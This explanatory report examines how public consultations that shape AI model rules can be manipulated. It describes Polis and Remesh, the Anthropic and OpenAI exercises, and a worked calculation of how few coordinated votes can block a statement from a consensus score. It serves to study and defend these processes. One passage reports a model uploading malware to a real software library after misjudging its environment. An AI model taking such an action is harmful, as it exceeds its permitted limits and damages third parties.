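# Manipulation and capture of open online consultations on AI rules

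## What these consultations are and what can go wrong

In an online consultation on AI rules, a company or public body asks many people over the internet how AI models should behave, and combines their answers into a result it can act on. The questions are everyday ones, such as whether a chatbot should argue one side of a political dispute, how explicit it may be about sex, or how hard it should push back on a conspiracy theory. Developers already answer such questions in long documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them using a set of written principles it calls a constitution. The company said in January 2026 that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Microsoft AI released a draft of its own document, the *Humanist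 AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026.

Company employees write these documents and choose their own advisers. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers on its current constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, pointed out that Anthropic itself does not present the text as a constitution that flows from the governed. Public consultations are an attempt to give the public some say. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers alone should not decide how a model behaves. OpenAI gave much the same reason in *Collective alignment* (2025), and added that it wanted to increase the legitimacy of the way it shapes its models. A company that seeks legitimacy from a consultation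 has a stake in its outcome.

The two best documented consultations by AI companies are Anthropic's in 2023, with about 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI's in 2025, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Both companies recruited their participants rather than letting anyone join. Most evidence about open consultations therefore comes from government consultations, crowdsourced fact-checking on social media, and studies of voting data from the platform Polis. Applying those findings to AI companies is an inference, though often a reasonable one.

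### What a participant sees and does

Polis is an open-source platform that governments, journalists and activists have used for more than a decade. *Polis*, a paper by its makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), describes how it works. A participant sees a short description of the topic and, under it, one brief statement with three choices: agree, disagree or pass. After each vote, the next statement appears. Participants can also add statements for others to vote on. They can do nothing else, and without a reply button nobody can drag the conversation into a quarrel. In Anthropic's exercise, the request on the page was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to the company's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Most people only vote. The *FAQ* of the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives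 a ratio of about ten voters to every writer.

Participants see statements in a semi-random order that favours new statements, ones that many people agree with and ones that help to tell participants apart. Meanwhile, the software sorts participants into opinion groups based on how similar their votes are. The convener (the organisation that runs the consultation) can choose to show participants a map of these groups. Polis excludes anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes from the analysis. Because it analyses only the votes and not the wording of statements, it works in any language, but it also counts votes from bored, dishonest or fake participants like any others unless somebody checks.

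Remesh, a commercial platform whose users include market researchers and the United Nations, feels more like a fast group interview. The convener sends an open question, and the participant types an answer of up to 500 characters. The participant then does short exercises on other people's answers, either saying whether they agree with a single answer or choosing the better of two, with options such as disagreeing with both. In a live session, a two-minute question leaves time for 15 to 20 exercises, according to Remesh's help page for conveners, *Question Type*. In the self-paced version, nearly everyone does ten.

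Participants can't rate every answer, so software estimates the missing ratings. Suppose 300 people answer a live question. Twenty exercises show each of them at most 40 of the other 299 answers, so at least 85 per cent of the possible ratings must be estimates. Remesh's *Percent Agree* describes the method. The software gives each participant a score for each answer, above zero for agreement and below zero for disagreement. It fills in the missing scores from the pattern of votes, then divides the number of participants with a score above zero by the number who answered the question. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent for such estimates. A false vote can therefore also shift the ratings that the software estimates for other participants.

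### From invitation to trained model

Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, describes the process that Polis and Remesh share. People respond to a prompt, people evaluate the responses, and the system distils the evaluations into an output. When the output is to govern an AI model, there is more at either end, and the whole chain has seven stages:

1. Invitation: the convener decides who may take part and how they hear about it.
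2. Statements: the convener writes seed statements so that the first arrivals have something to vote on, participants add their own, and moderators let statements through or remove them.
3. Votes: participants judge the statements.
4. Scoring: software turns the votes into numbers. Polis can rank statements by group-aware consensus, the estimated agreement rates of all opinion groups multiplied together. This is a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.
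5. Selection: the convener decides which statements count as the result.
6. Rewriting as rules: staff or a language model turn the chosen statements into instructions for an AI model.
7. Training: the rules feed the training signal, the judgements, rankings or scores that tell a model which responses to prefer.

A 2015 government consultation in Taiwan illustrates how much happens before the analysis begins. The organisers of vTaiwan, a participatory law-making process, used Polis to ask how the country should regulate Uber. They invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a more varied public. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements they found unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After this moderation and the seven-vote minimum, Small and colleagues had 98 statements and 1,238 people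 left to analyse. Two opinion groups formed, with the anti-Uber group about twice the size of the pro-Uber one, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*. Both groups supported points such as liability insurance for drivers and fair regulation. None of this was improper, but about half the statements and more than a third of the people were excluded before the analysis began, and a convener with other aims could have used the same powers differently.

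### Four sources of distortion

Manipulation means deliberately making a consultation's results misrepresent what its participants, or the public it was meant to hear from, think. Capture means lasting control of a consultation's agenda or result by one interest, which may be an outside group or the convener. Unintended flaws are not manipulation, but people can exploit them. On Polis, for example, statements submitted early collect more votes because more people see them, as Small and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who knows this can gain an advantage by submitting statements as soon as the consultation opens.

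Manipulation can come from coordinated voting, fake participants, organised campaigns or the convener, and these differ in whether anybody has to lie.

In coordinated voting, real participants follow a shared plan for their votes. They use their true identities but may misreport their opinions. For example, members might endorse statements they disagree with so that they are placed in a different opinion group, then vote to raise that group's support for the one statement they care about. If every member votes sincerely, the plan only increases turnout.

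Fake participants misrepresent how many people are taking part. One person or organisation controls many accounts, usually called Sybil accounts, and presents them as separate people. Even if the controller sincerely believes in every vote the accounts cast, the consultation will report a thousand supporters where there is one. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that advances in AI are making humans and machines harder to tell apart online. On Polis, a fake participant can vote without writing anything.

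An organised campaign can skew a consultation without lying. A company, union or advocacy group recruits many participants, usually real people, to support a prepared position, and they do so because they agree with it. The result can then misrepresent public opinion even when it accurately reflects the participants' views.

The convener can also bias the result without lying, by framing the question, writing the seed statements, inviting one population and not another, removing a statement as a duplicate, or choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". OpenAI listed as a limitation of its own exercise that the prompts it selected in advance shaped the feedback. Such bias may be innocent, and outsiders can seldom prove otherwise, because each of these choices also has an ordinary use.

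An identity check, the obvious precaution, therefore helps against fake participants and does little about the rest.

### Attack or participation?

Organised campaigns are the hardest of the four to judge, because the same surge of people can look like an attack or like democracy working. During Taiwan's consultation on Airbnb, the company emailed all its members in the country and asked them to show their support on the Polis page, according to Audrey Tang, who worked on the process and served as Taiwan's digital minister. This was an attempt to sway public rule-making, but most of the Airbnb users who came did not give the support the email asked for. Some wanted the service to satisfy existing laws, some wanted duties for landlords, and some wanted guarantees of quality and a ban on hotel chains posing as private homes. Only a minority wanted the government to stay out. Tang added that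 the organisers treated people who had never used Airbnb as at least equally important and merged their concerns into the agenda. By Tang's account, Airbnb later offered insurance for tenants and helped the ministry find hosts with ten suspiciously similar homes, a practice that participants had agreed they wanted to prevent.

The story is encouraging, but it comes from one of the organisers, and nobody can say what the result would have been without the email. The organisers also planned to show participants a timeline based on Wikipedia data, but somebody edited Wikipedia first. Tang blamed Airbnb or people sympathetic to it, but admitted having no proof that an employee was responsible.

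The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, argues in *Gaming Polis* that a surge of participants from one opinion camp is "extremely valuable" and is not gaming. The convener may know less than it thinks about what that camp believes and how its views compare with other people's, and the camp's members may never have had a chance to respond to anyone else's opinions. In *Extremism*, the organisation adds that people with supposedly extreme views tend to agree with plenty of other statements, and it tells moderators to leave such views in unless they are abusive.

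This is a good argument when the purpose is to learn what positions exist and where they overlap, because a crowd from one camp can bring information that the convener did not have. It is much weaker when the convener uses percentages or sets a score that a statement must reach. Then it matters whether 50 or 5,000 people came from one side, and the convener can only interpret the number with some idea of how large that camp is in the wider public. Goldberg and colleagues describe a related problem on platforms that maximise engagement, where small groups of extreme users can crowd out the moderate majority. Polis does not rank statements to keep people scrolling, but its totals still depend on who takes part.

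The Computational Democracy Project accepts that people could game Polis in several ways. It says many of these would be trivial to detect in the data, and it won't give details for fear of speeding up an arms race. Withholding them may be prudent, but it leaves outsiders with no way to test the claim.

### Open participation and recruited panels

One answer to the problem of who turns up is to recruit a panel instead of leaving participation open to anyone with the link. The convener or a survey company chooses the participants and usually pays them. The model is the opinion poll, which rests on what Revel and Pénigaud call the microcosm hypothesis, the idea that a perfectly random sample can stand for the whole population within a margin of error. A large number of participants is no substitute for random selection. The largest Polis conversation, in Germany, drew over 33,000 people and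 nearly two million votes. The Computational Democracy Project calls this more than enough scale to sample any population, but only "with random sampling", and 33,000 volunteers may well represent the public less accurately than 1,000 people drawn by lot.

Mass emails don't work against a panel, because their recipients cannot join it. The drawback is that the convener controls who takes part, and a recruited panel may not be a random sample. OpenAI required participants to read English and acknowledged that its criteria introduced selection bias.

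A consultation can combine a small panel with input from the wider public. The 84 citizens on Austria's climate assembly used Polis in 2022 to reach more than 5,000 other Austrians, according to The Computational Democracy Project. For AI, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans that would choose among model constitutions, some of them submitted by members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures. Under that design, an organised campaign could submit a constitution but would have no vote on it.

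### Why training raises the stakes

The harm a distorted result can do depends on how the convener uses it. In Taiwan, the Polis stage fed into face-to-face meetings and then into law-making, so officials and the losing side could question an odd finding before it bound anyone. Revel and Pénigaud want such results to guide collective decisions only as advice, and call binding uses dangerously misguided. Ovadya cautions that a single round elicits gut opinions, and that important decisions need experts, time and moderated deliberation.

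A rule that reaches training affects the model's replies to everyone who uses it. Most of those people will never have heard of the consultation, and they can't tell from a reply where the rule came from. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. The company could therefore train the model on a distorted rule and then test it against the same rule, in which case the model would appear to be behaving as intended.

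So far, companies do not feed consultation results directly into training. OpenAI reviewed its proposals internally, then adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside. This kind of review can catch a bad rule, but it also returns the final decision to the company that ran the consultation. Models also follow their rules imperfectly, as Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house think tank, conceded about Claude at the event the Harvard Gazette covered. This limits the harm from a bad rule, but only by accident.

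Microsoft held a six-week public consultation on its draft code after consulting experts and running focus groups, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The company promised a revised code towards the end of 2026, to guide the development of its models from 2027. Anyone with an interest in how those models behave therefore had a reason to respond, and to get others to do the same.

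## How two companies turned public input into model rules

Anthropic used the results of its consultation to train an experimental model, and OpenAI used its results to revise the Model Spec. Both companies recruited their panels, so neither exercise shows what would happen if anyone with the link could take part. They do show how many decisions go into turning votes into rules, and who makes those decisions.

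Anthropic ran its 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which looks for ways to give the public influence over AI. The organisation's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the work as one trial of what CIP calls Alignment Assemblies. An earlier trial took place with OpenAI in June 2023. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, it produced a list of AI risks ranked by public concern, which was to inform how developers test models and decide on their release. The Anthropic project went further because its result would be used to train a model.

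### Anthropic's panel

The team first had to decide who counted as the public. In the project's announcement, Huang and colleagues say they considered recruiting through social media advertisements, opinion articles, their own contacts, or groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, whose members would bring in others. Any of these would have made the consultation more open, but also easier for an organised group to fill. The team instead chose a survey company, PureSpectrum, which recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The sample was not matched by race because the company's tracking tools did not allow it.

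Two screening questions limited the panel to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic or garbled text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since a survey had found that 58 per cent of Americans knew of ChatGPT by March 2023. But knowing of a product is a much weaker test than having recently discussed it. The panel probably over-represented people who follow the subject, and its views on AI may have differed from those of the people the filter excluded. Because nobody could volunteer for the panel, outsiders with strong opinions could not have changed the outcome, though the survey company and whoever wrote the screening questions could have.

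### Statements in, statements out

Participants used a modified version of Polis. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. The team introduced this rule to reduce duplicates and nonsense, and it also slowed down anyone trying to flood the consultation with text.

The team wrote 21 seed statements to show the first participants what a usable statement looked like. Seven came from Anthropic's own constitution, including one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Some of the others were deliberately contentious, such as one saying that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another saying that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only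 the earliest voters were likely to see mostly seeds.

The lists that Huang and colleagues published partly support this. Nine of the 21 seeds (43 per cent) reappear among the final 75 principles, alone or merged with similar statements. The cut-off the team later used let through somewhat fewer than half of all statements, so the seeds as a whole had no visible advantage. Five of the seven seeds from Anthropic's constitution got in, compared with four of the other fourteen. The most likely reason is that hardly anybody objects to rules like the one against torture. Seeds can also influence what participants think of writing, which these counts don't measure.

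Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project, which moderated alone using criteria set in advance, reduced them to 275. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, along with those about what the product could do rather than what values it should have. Where possible, the moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

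Some removals were matters of judgement. The moderators rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that the model had no way to do so. That was true of chatbots in 2023, but three years later the Harvard Gazette described a case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded malware to a real public software library after wrongly concluding that it was working on a simulated internet. Such a model could presumably also report a crime, and whether it should is now an open question about values. The moderators had more room to change the outcome than any participant did. Anthropic published the data from before and after processing, so outsiders can look for removed statements that they think should have stayed.

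### From votes to a constitution

The participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The 275 surviving statements received at most 139 votes each on average, from about one participant in seven. The software found two opinion groups and gave each statement a group-aware consensus score. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The scores did not determine how many public statements to include, so the team matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. That document contained 95 distinct ideas, with some principles containing several. Two people independently broke the public statements down into ideas and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team then took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 ideas from the public. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches if 85 per cent of each group agrees with it.

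The reason was that Anthropic's training method worked with a document of that length and density, and nobody knew how well it would work with a very different one. This was sensible for an experiment, but it meant that the length of a company document determined which public statements counted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold had no true reference point. They could have matched the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution, which was 58, or kept every statement and weighted it in training by its score, so whoever chose the method could have changed the result without altering any votes.

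Statements with little support were left out, including one that "AI should be an ordained minister", as were statements on which the two groups disagreed. Anthropic gave two examples of conflicting public statements, one that put the common good above individual preferences or rights and one that put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Participants were divided over both, but the team had written them, and they appear word for word in the list of seed statements.

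Huang and colleagues take the generally high agreement as a sign that public participation in AI could bridge partisan divides. The evidence for this is weak. Most of the successful statements are very general, and people who agree that an AI should be fair may disagree about what a fair answer on abortion would be. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it, and they suggest that future consultations show participants examples of model behaviour, as OpenAI later did.

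Three people then independently grouped similar statements and combined them, again settling disagreements by discussion. For example, they merged six statements about avoiding harm into three, and three about racism, sexism and discrimination into one. Keeping the duplicates would have given extra weight to ideas that many people had thought of. Majority views might deserve that weight, or the duplicates might only reflect that participants had not seen one another's statements. Huang and colleagues debated whether to merge and were not sure they had made the right choice. Merging also meant that no participant had voted on the combined wording.

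Finally, the team reworded each statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They had considered leaving the public's words untouched and asking for the response most consistent with each statement. That would have left less room for editing, but they preferred to keep the style of a constitution they knew worked.

The finished document has 75 principles and shares roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's own constitution. It has more about objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it describes good behaviour more often than it forbids bad behaviour. It is also less polished. The list Anthropic published includes principles for choosing the response that is "more convenient" and the one with "the least jealousy towards humans". Another principle is to go along with the flow of conversation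 "without filter", which is hard to reconcile with the many principles about avoiding harm. The team included each principle independently and left the model to resolve such conflicts.

### Two nearly identical models

Anthropic then trained two models the size of Claude Instant, one of its smaller models at the time. It trained one with the public constitution and the other with its own. It kept the training data, settings, number of steps and random seeds the same so that any difference between the models would come from the constitutions.

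The constitution was only one influence on how the models behaved. In training, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. The team used the same prompts for both models, which Huang and colleagues later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. Early versions of both models were also annoying. One responded to "hey" by apologizing for its previous harmful responses. The training data had rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness, so the engineers had to reduce the weight given to harmlessness. Participants had no say in this setting, which mattered much more than the team had expected.

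The two finished models scored almost the same on standard tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the public model scored 72.3 per cent and the company model 72.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6 and 85.2. Human raters, who made 500 comparisons for each pair of models, found no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated the company model slightly better on harmlessness, a difference that Huang and colleagues describe as only just statistically significant. The project's announcement had reported no significant difference at all.

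The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, including age, religion and disability. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The paper suggests that the principle about disability may explain the larger improvement in that category. This is plausible, but with only one model trained on each constitution, it is difficult to tell which principle had which effect.

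OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions about political opinions with those of real Americans. On this test, the answers of the model trained on the public's principles were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe that the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. If so, following the participants' principles made the model's answers less like theirs.

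The clearest differences appeared in individual replies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the company model gave no view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the company model wrote one and the public model refused, apparently because of the harmless-sounding principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Two authors wrote test prompts after reading both constitutions, aiming to draw out differences, so these examples show that a single principle can change a reply but not how often it does. The team could not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

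### OpenAI's panel ranks answers

By February 2025, OpenAI had made some changes to its Model Spec after pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In a larger exercise that OpenAI published that August, participants judged specific replies and did not have to read the Spec. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could explain their choices in their own language.

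Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each one, they ranked four responses, explained the ranking and scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria. According to *CoVal*, a later analysis of the same study (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the prompts were synthetic and covered twelve principles in the Spec that people could reasonably dispute, such as being empathetic or not responding with erotica or gore. A language model generated different views of the ideal answer, then wrote responses to match them.

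OpenAI therefore controlled the agenda more tightly than Anthropic had. Anthropic's participants could show their statements to strangers on Polis, but nobody else saw the criteria that an OpenAI participant wrote. This protects against a group that wants to push its own topic onto other participants. It also means the rankings could not have shown a concern outside the selected prompts, even if the whole panel had shared it.

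OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with the Spec using the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that was given the Spec and ranked the same four responses against it. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

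The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much of the agreement came from the Spec itself. OpenAI points out that the ranker's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which likely influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's wording. Phrases such as "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can also support several rankings, and a different model might choose another one. Whoever selected the ranking model could therefore have changed which disagreements looked worth fixing.

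### From rankings to the Model Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, suggested changes to the Spec, and used the ranker to test which changes brought the Spec closer to participants' views. In the human-led version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each change's intent.

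The researcher noticed things that the automated system missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one person can't read the explanations of a much larger crowd, and that person's interpretation can also change the result. The automated system can handle a larger crowd, but it depends on the ranker's interpretation of the Spec. Both methods required inferring general rules from reactions to particular answers. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, though it acknowledges that it would have needed to ask people about the proposed changes to be sure.

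Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the study could not show. For instance, a participant ranking four answers to one political request had no particular reason to consider what would happen if a campaign made the same request a million times. Proposed changes were also less likely to succeed for rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had more chance of changing a default than a hard limit that users and developers cannot override.

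One change that OpenAI adopted mainly clarified its existing rule on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, with the same exception, and adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician or party.

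Participants had less success where they wanted something new. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports substantial support for more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more research and product work.

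The internal review blocked the rule on tailored political content that the panel preferred. As far as anyone knows, that preference came from ordinary participants. The review would also have blocked the rule if a political consultancy had filled the panel to get it.

### Where things stood in late 2026

OpenAI has since found another use for the 2025 panel. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria that participants had rated or written, about 15,000 of them for 986 prompts after cleaning. They tested the criteria on new responses with 982 people, 685 of whom had been in the original study. When two responses scored differently on the criteria, a rater preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs.

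The scoring formula determines how much a single participant counts. In the full version, a response that meets a criterion earns that criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5 on a scale from −10 to 10. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion is worth 10 points. A criterion that one participant writes and rates at 10 is also worth 10 points, because nobody else sees it and the fourth root of 1 is 1. Criteria rated by many people therefore get only a modest advantage, which keeps unusual views visible but would also help someone who wanted to add an extreme criterion. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and warn that it often reflects the panel's dominant views. They present both versions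 as ways to diagnose how models behave, and caution that a higher score is not always better.

For the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic consulted outside experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro. The Harvard Gazette names Jordi Weinstock, a law lecturer at Harvard, among the reviewers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, credits Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith with driving the work. The experts could comment on a draft, but they were chosen for their expertise and not to represent the public. The document runs to 84 pages, much of it explanation. It would be hard to produce such a text from one-line statements, like those collected in the 2023 project, without leaving most of the writing to someone else.

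In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that the new constitution also doesn't settle who must approve later changes. The blogger suggests that Anthropic should always ask Askell and the latest Claude Opus model, and announce publicly if it overrules either of them. At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). One revision reorganised the Spec around five values, such as minimising harm and being honest and transparent, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Since employees approve each revision, they can remove a sentence that was added because of a consultation without holding another one. In June 2026, Frazier was still complaining that the public had little or no oversight of the models that the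 US government was adopting.

Microsoft's consultation on its draft code may bring outside comments closer to training, but not before 2027. OpenAI's ordinary feedback channels are a more established open route. OpenAI says many changes to the Model Spec since 2024 have come from public feedback, including feedback forms, public critiques and organised consultations, and it trains its models towards the Spec. This route is less direct than training on votes, because employees read the comments and decide what to do with them. It is also much easier to enter than either company's panel, since a trade association or a campaign with a mailing list can send comments without waiting for a survey company to select its members.

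## How votes become consensus, and how coordinated voting changes it

Anthropic applied its cut-off, a group-aware consensus score of 0.723, to votes from a recruited panel. If a company used the same cut-off in a consultation open to anyone, an organised bloc could try to push statements above or below it. The number of people the bloc would need depends on how Polis calculates the score.

### From votes to opinion groups

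Polis starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty, because most participants vote on only some statements. The software fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If 60 people agree with a statement, 20 disagree and 20 pass, the software enters 0.4 for everyone who has not voted on it.

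The table also contains votes that nobody cast, because Polis records every writer as agreeing with their own statement. Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse* and used writers' other votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements. Writers would probably have disagreed with 18.5 per cent of the statements for which a prediction was possible. Perhaps some people submit a view they oppose to see how others vote on it.

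Polis requires seven votes before it groups a participant, because the averages it fills in for missing votes would otherwise cluster people with few votes in the middle. Small and colleagues call this minimum somewhat arbitrary, and according to Gelauff the software makes exceptions for people who have voted on every available statement and for very small conversations. The rule excludes many casual visitors. A quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and fewer than one in ten demonstrably came back for another. The rule would do little to hinder a coordinated bloc, because seven votes take about a minute at the typical participant's pace.

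A consultation with 275 statements gives each participant 275 coordinates, too many to show on a map. Polis reduces them to two using principal components analysis, which finds the direction in which people's votes differ most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, the first direction separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in the votes. The second related mostly to regulation and accounted for 6.2 per cent. The software therefore discarded more than 70 per cent of the variation before forming any groups. A minority that differs from everyone else only in some third direction will not show up as a group.

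Participants with few votes would otherwise sit close to the centre, so Polis moves them outwards. It multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far out. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this can overcorrect early on, because participants tend to see the most divisive statements first. A few votes can therefore move a newcomer towards the edge of the map.

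The software then groups the points with k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats the last two steps. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the clearest separation. A new number must give the clearest separation four times in a row before Polis adopts it. K-means is common, but *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions whether its objective suits deliberation and points to "fair clustering" methods, which aim to represent participants' attitudes more fairly.

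Polis sorts participants into at least two groups, so it divides them even when they mostly agree. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had the reported number of groups, 85 had two and only three had five. vTaiwan's consultation on AI regulation also produced five groups, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

The number of groups is less certain than it appears. Each calculation starts from the result of the previous one, so the groups depend on earlier results as well as on the final votes, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. Recalculating from the final votes alone gave the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. Gelauff does not claim that either number is correct. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the consensus score, which depends on the number of groups.

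### The consensus score

For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), where votes include passes. The added 1 and 2 stop a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If nine out of ten voters in a group agree, the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, and if nobody in the group has voted, it is one half. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates to get the group-aware consensus score, so two groups at 0.9 and 0.8 produce a score of 0.72.

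Multiplying the groups' agreement rates lowers the score when any group disagrees, but also when there are more groups. If 90 per cent of every group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. To reach 0.723, two equally favourable groups each need about 85 per cent agreement, while five each need about 94 per cent. A convener who sets a pass mark before knowing the number of groups therefore doesn't know how much agreement it will require.

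### How many votes a bloc needs

In this illustrative example, a statement receives 140 votes, about the average in Anthropic's exercise, with 84 from group A and 56 from group B. To keep the arithmetic simple, we hold the groups fixed and ignore the smoothing, so a group's agreement rate is its agreements divided by its votes.

Suppose 90 per cent of each group agrees with a statement. Its score is 0.81, so it passes. A bloc then casts seven votes, all disagreeing, and the software counts its members in group B. Agreement in B falls from about 50 in 56 votes to about 50 in 63, or 80 per cent, and the score drops to 0.72. The statement no longer passes, although 86 per cent of all voters still agree with it.

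Getting an unpopular statement in is much harder. If 90 per cent of A agrees but only 30 per cent of B does, the score is 0.27. The bloc must raise B's agreement to just over 80 per cent, which takes 144 agreeing votes, more than all other participants combined cast on the statement.

| Agreement before the bloc arrives | What the bloc does | Extra votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 90% | Disagrees, counted in B | 7 |
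| A 90%, B 90% | Disagrees, counted in A | 11 |
| A 100%, B 100% | Disagrees, counted in B | 22 |
| A 90%, B 30% | Agrees, counted in B | 144 |
| A 90%, B 30% | Agrees, counted in A | No number is enough |

Attacking the smaller group takes fewer votes, since each one changes the agreement rate more. The bloc can also pass instead of disagreeing. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so seven passes would block the statement as effectively as seven disagreements, without anyone recording an objection.

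Faking support takes many votes mainly because the pass mark is high, not because the scores are multiplied. A plain rule requiring 85 per cent support overall would have taken 178 extra votes to admit the statement that B dislikes, compared with 144 under multiplication. Multiplication adds the requirement that the software count the votes in B. If it counts the bloc in A instead, the bloc can raise A's support to nearly 100 per cent at most, and the score stays below 0.3.

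To be placed in group B, members of the bloc would have to vote as B does on the statements that divide the groups. Polis's optional map shows those statements when a participant clicks on a group. This helps honest participants understand the other side, but it would also show the bloc which statements to match B on.

Including the smoothing changes the totals slightly, to six votes for exclusion and 156 for inclusion. Assuming that the groups stay fixed is a bigger simplification. Seven newcomers may barely change the map, but 144 would make up nearly three quarters of B's voters on this statement and could easily change it substantially. If a convener takes a fixed number of statements from the top of the ranking, as Anthropic did, the bloc must outrank rival statements instead of reaching a fixed score, and every statement it pushes out is replaced by another.

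### The minority veto

A bloc that votes differently enough from everyone else may become a third group. If the seven objectors do, their agreement rate without smoothing is zero, which makes the statement's score zero however A and B vote. With smoothing, their rate is 1/9 and the score is about 0.09. Recruiting more supporters in A and B can't raise the score much, since even unanimous agreement there would leave it below 0.12.

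If nobody in the third group votes on the statement, Polis assigns the group the default rate of one half, and the smoothed score drops from 0.79 to 0.39. To bring the score back above the threshold, the group's members would have to cast at least ten votes, all agreeing with the statement. A statement submitted late in a consultation could fail for this reason alone, even if nobody meant to block it.

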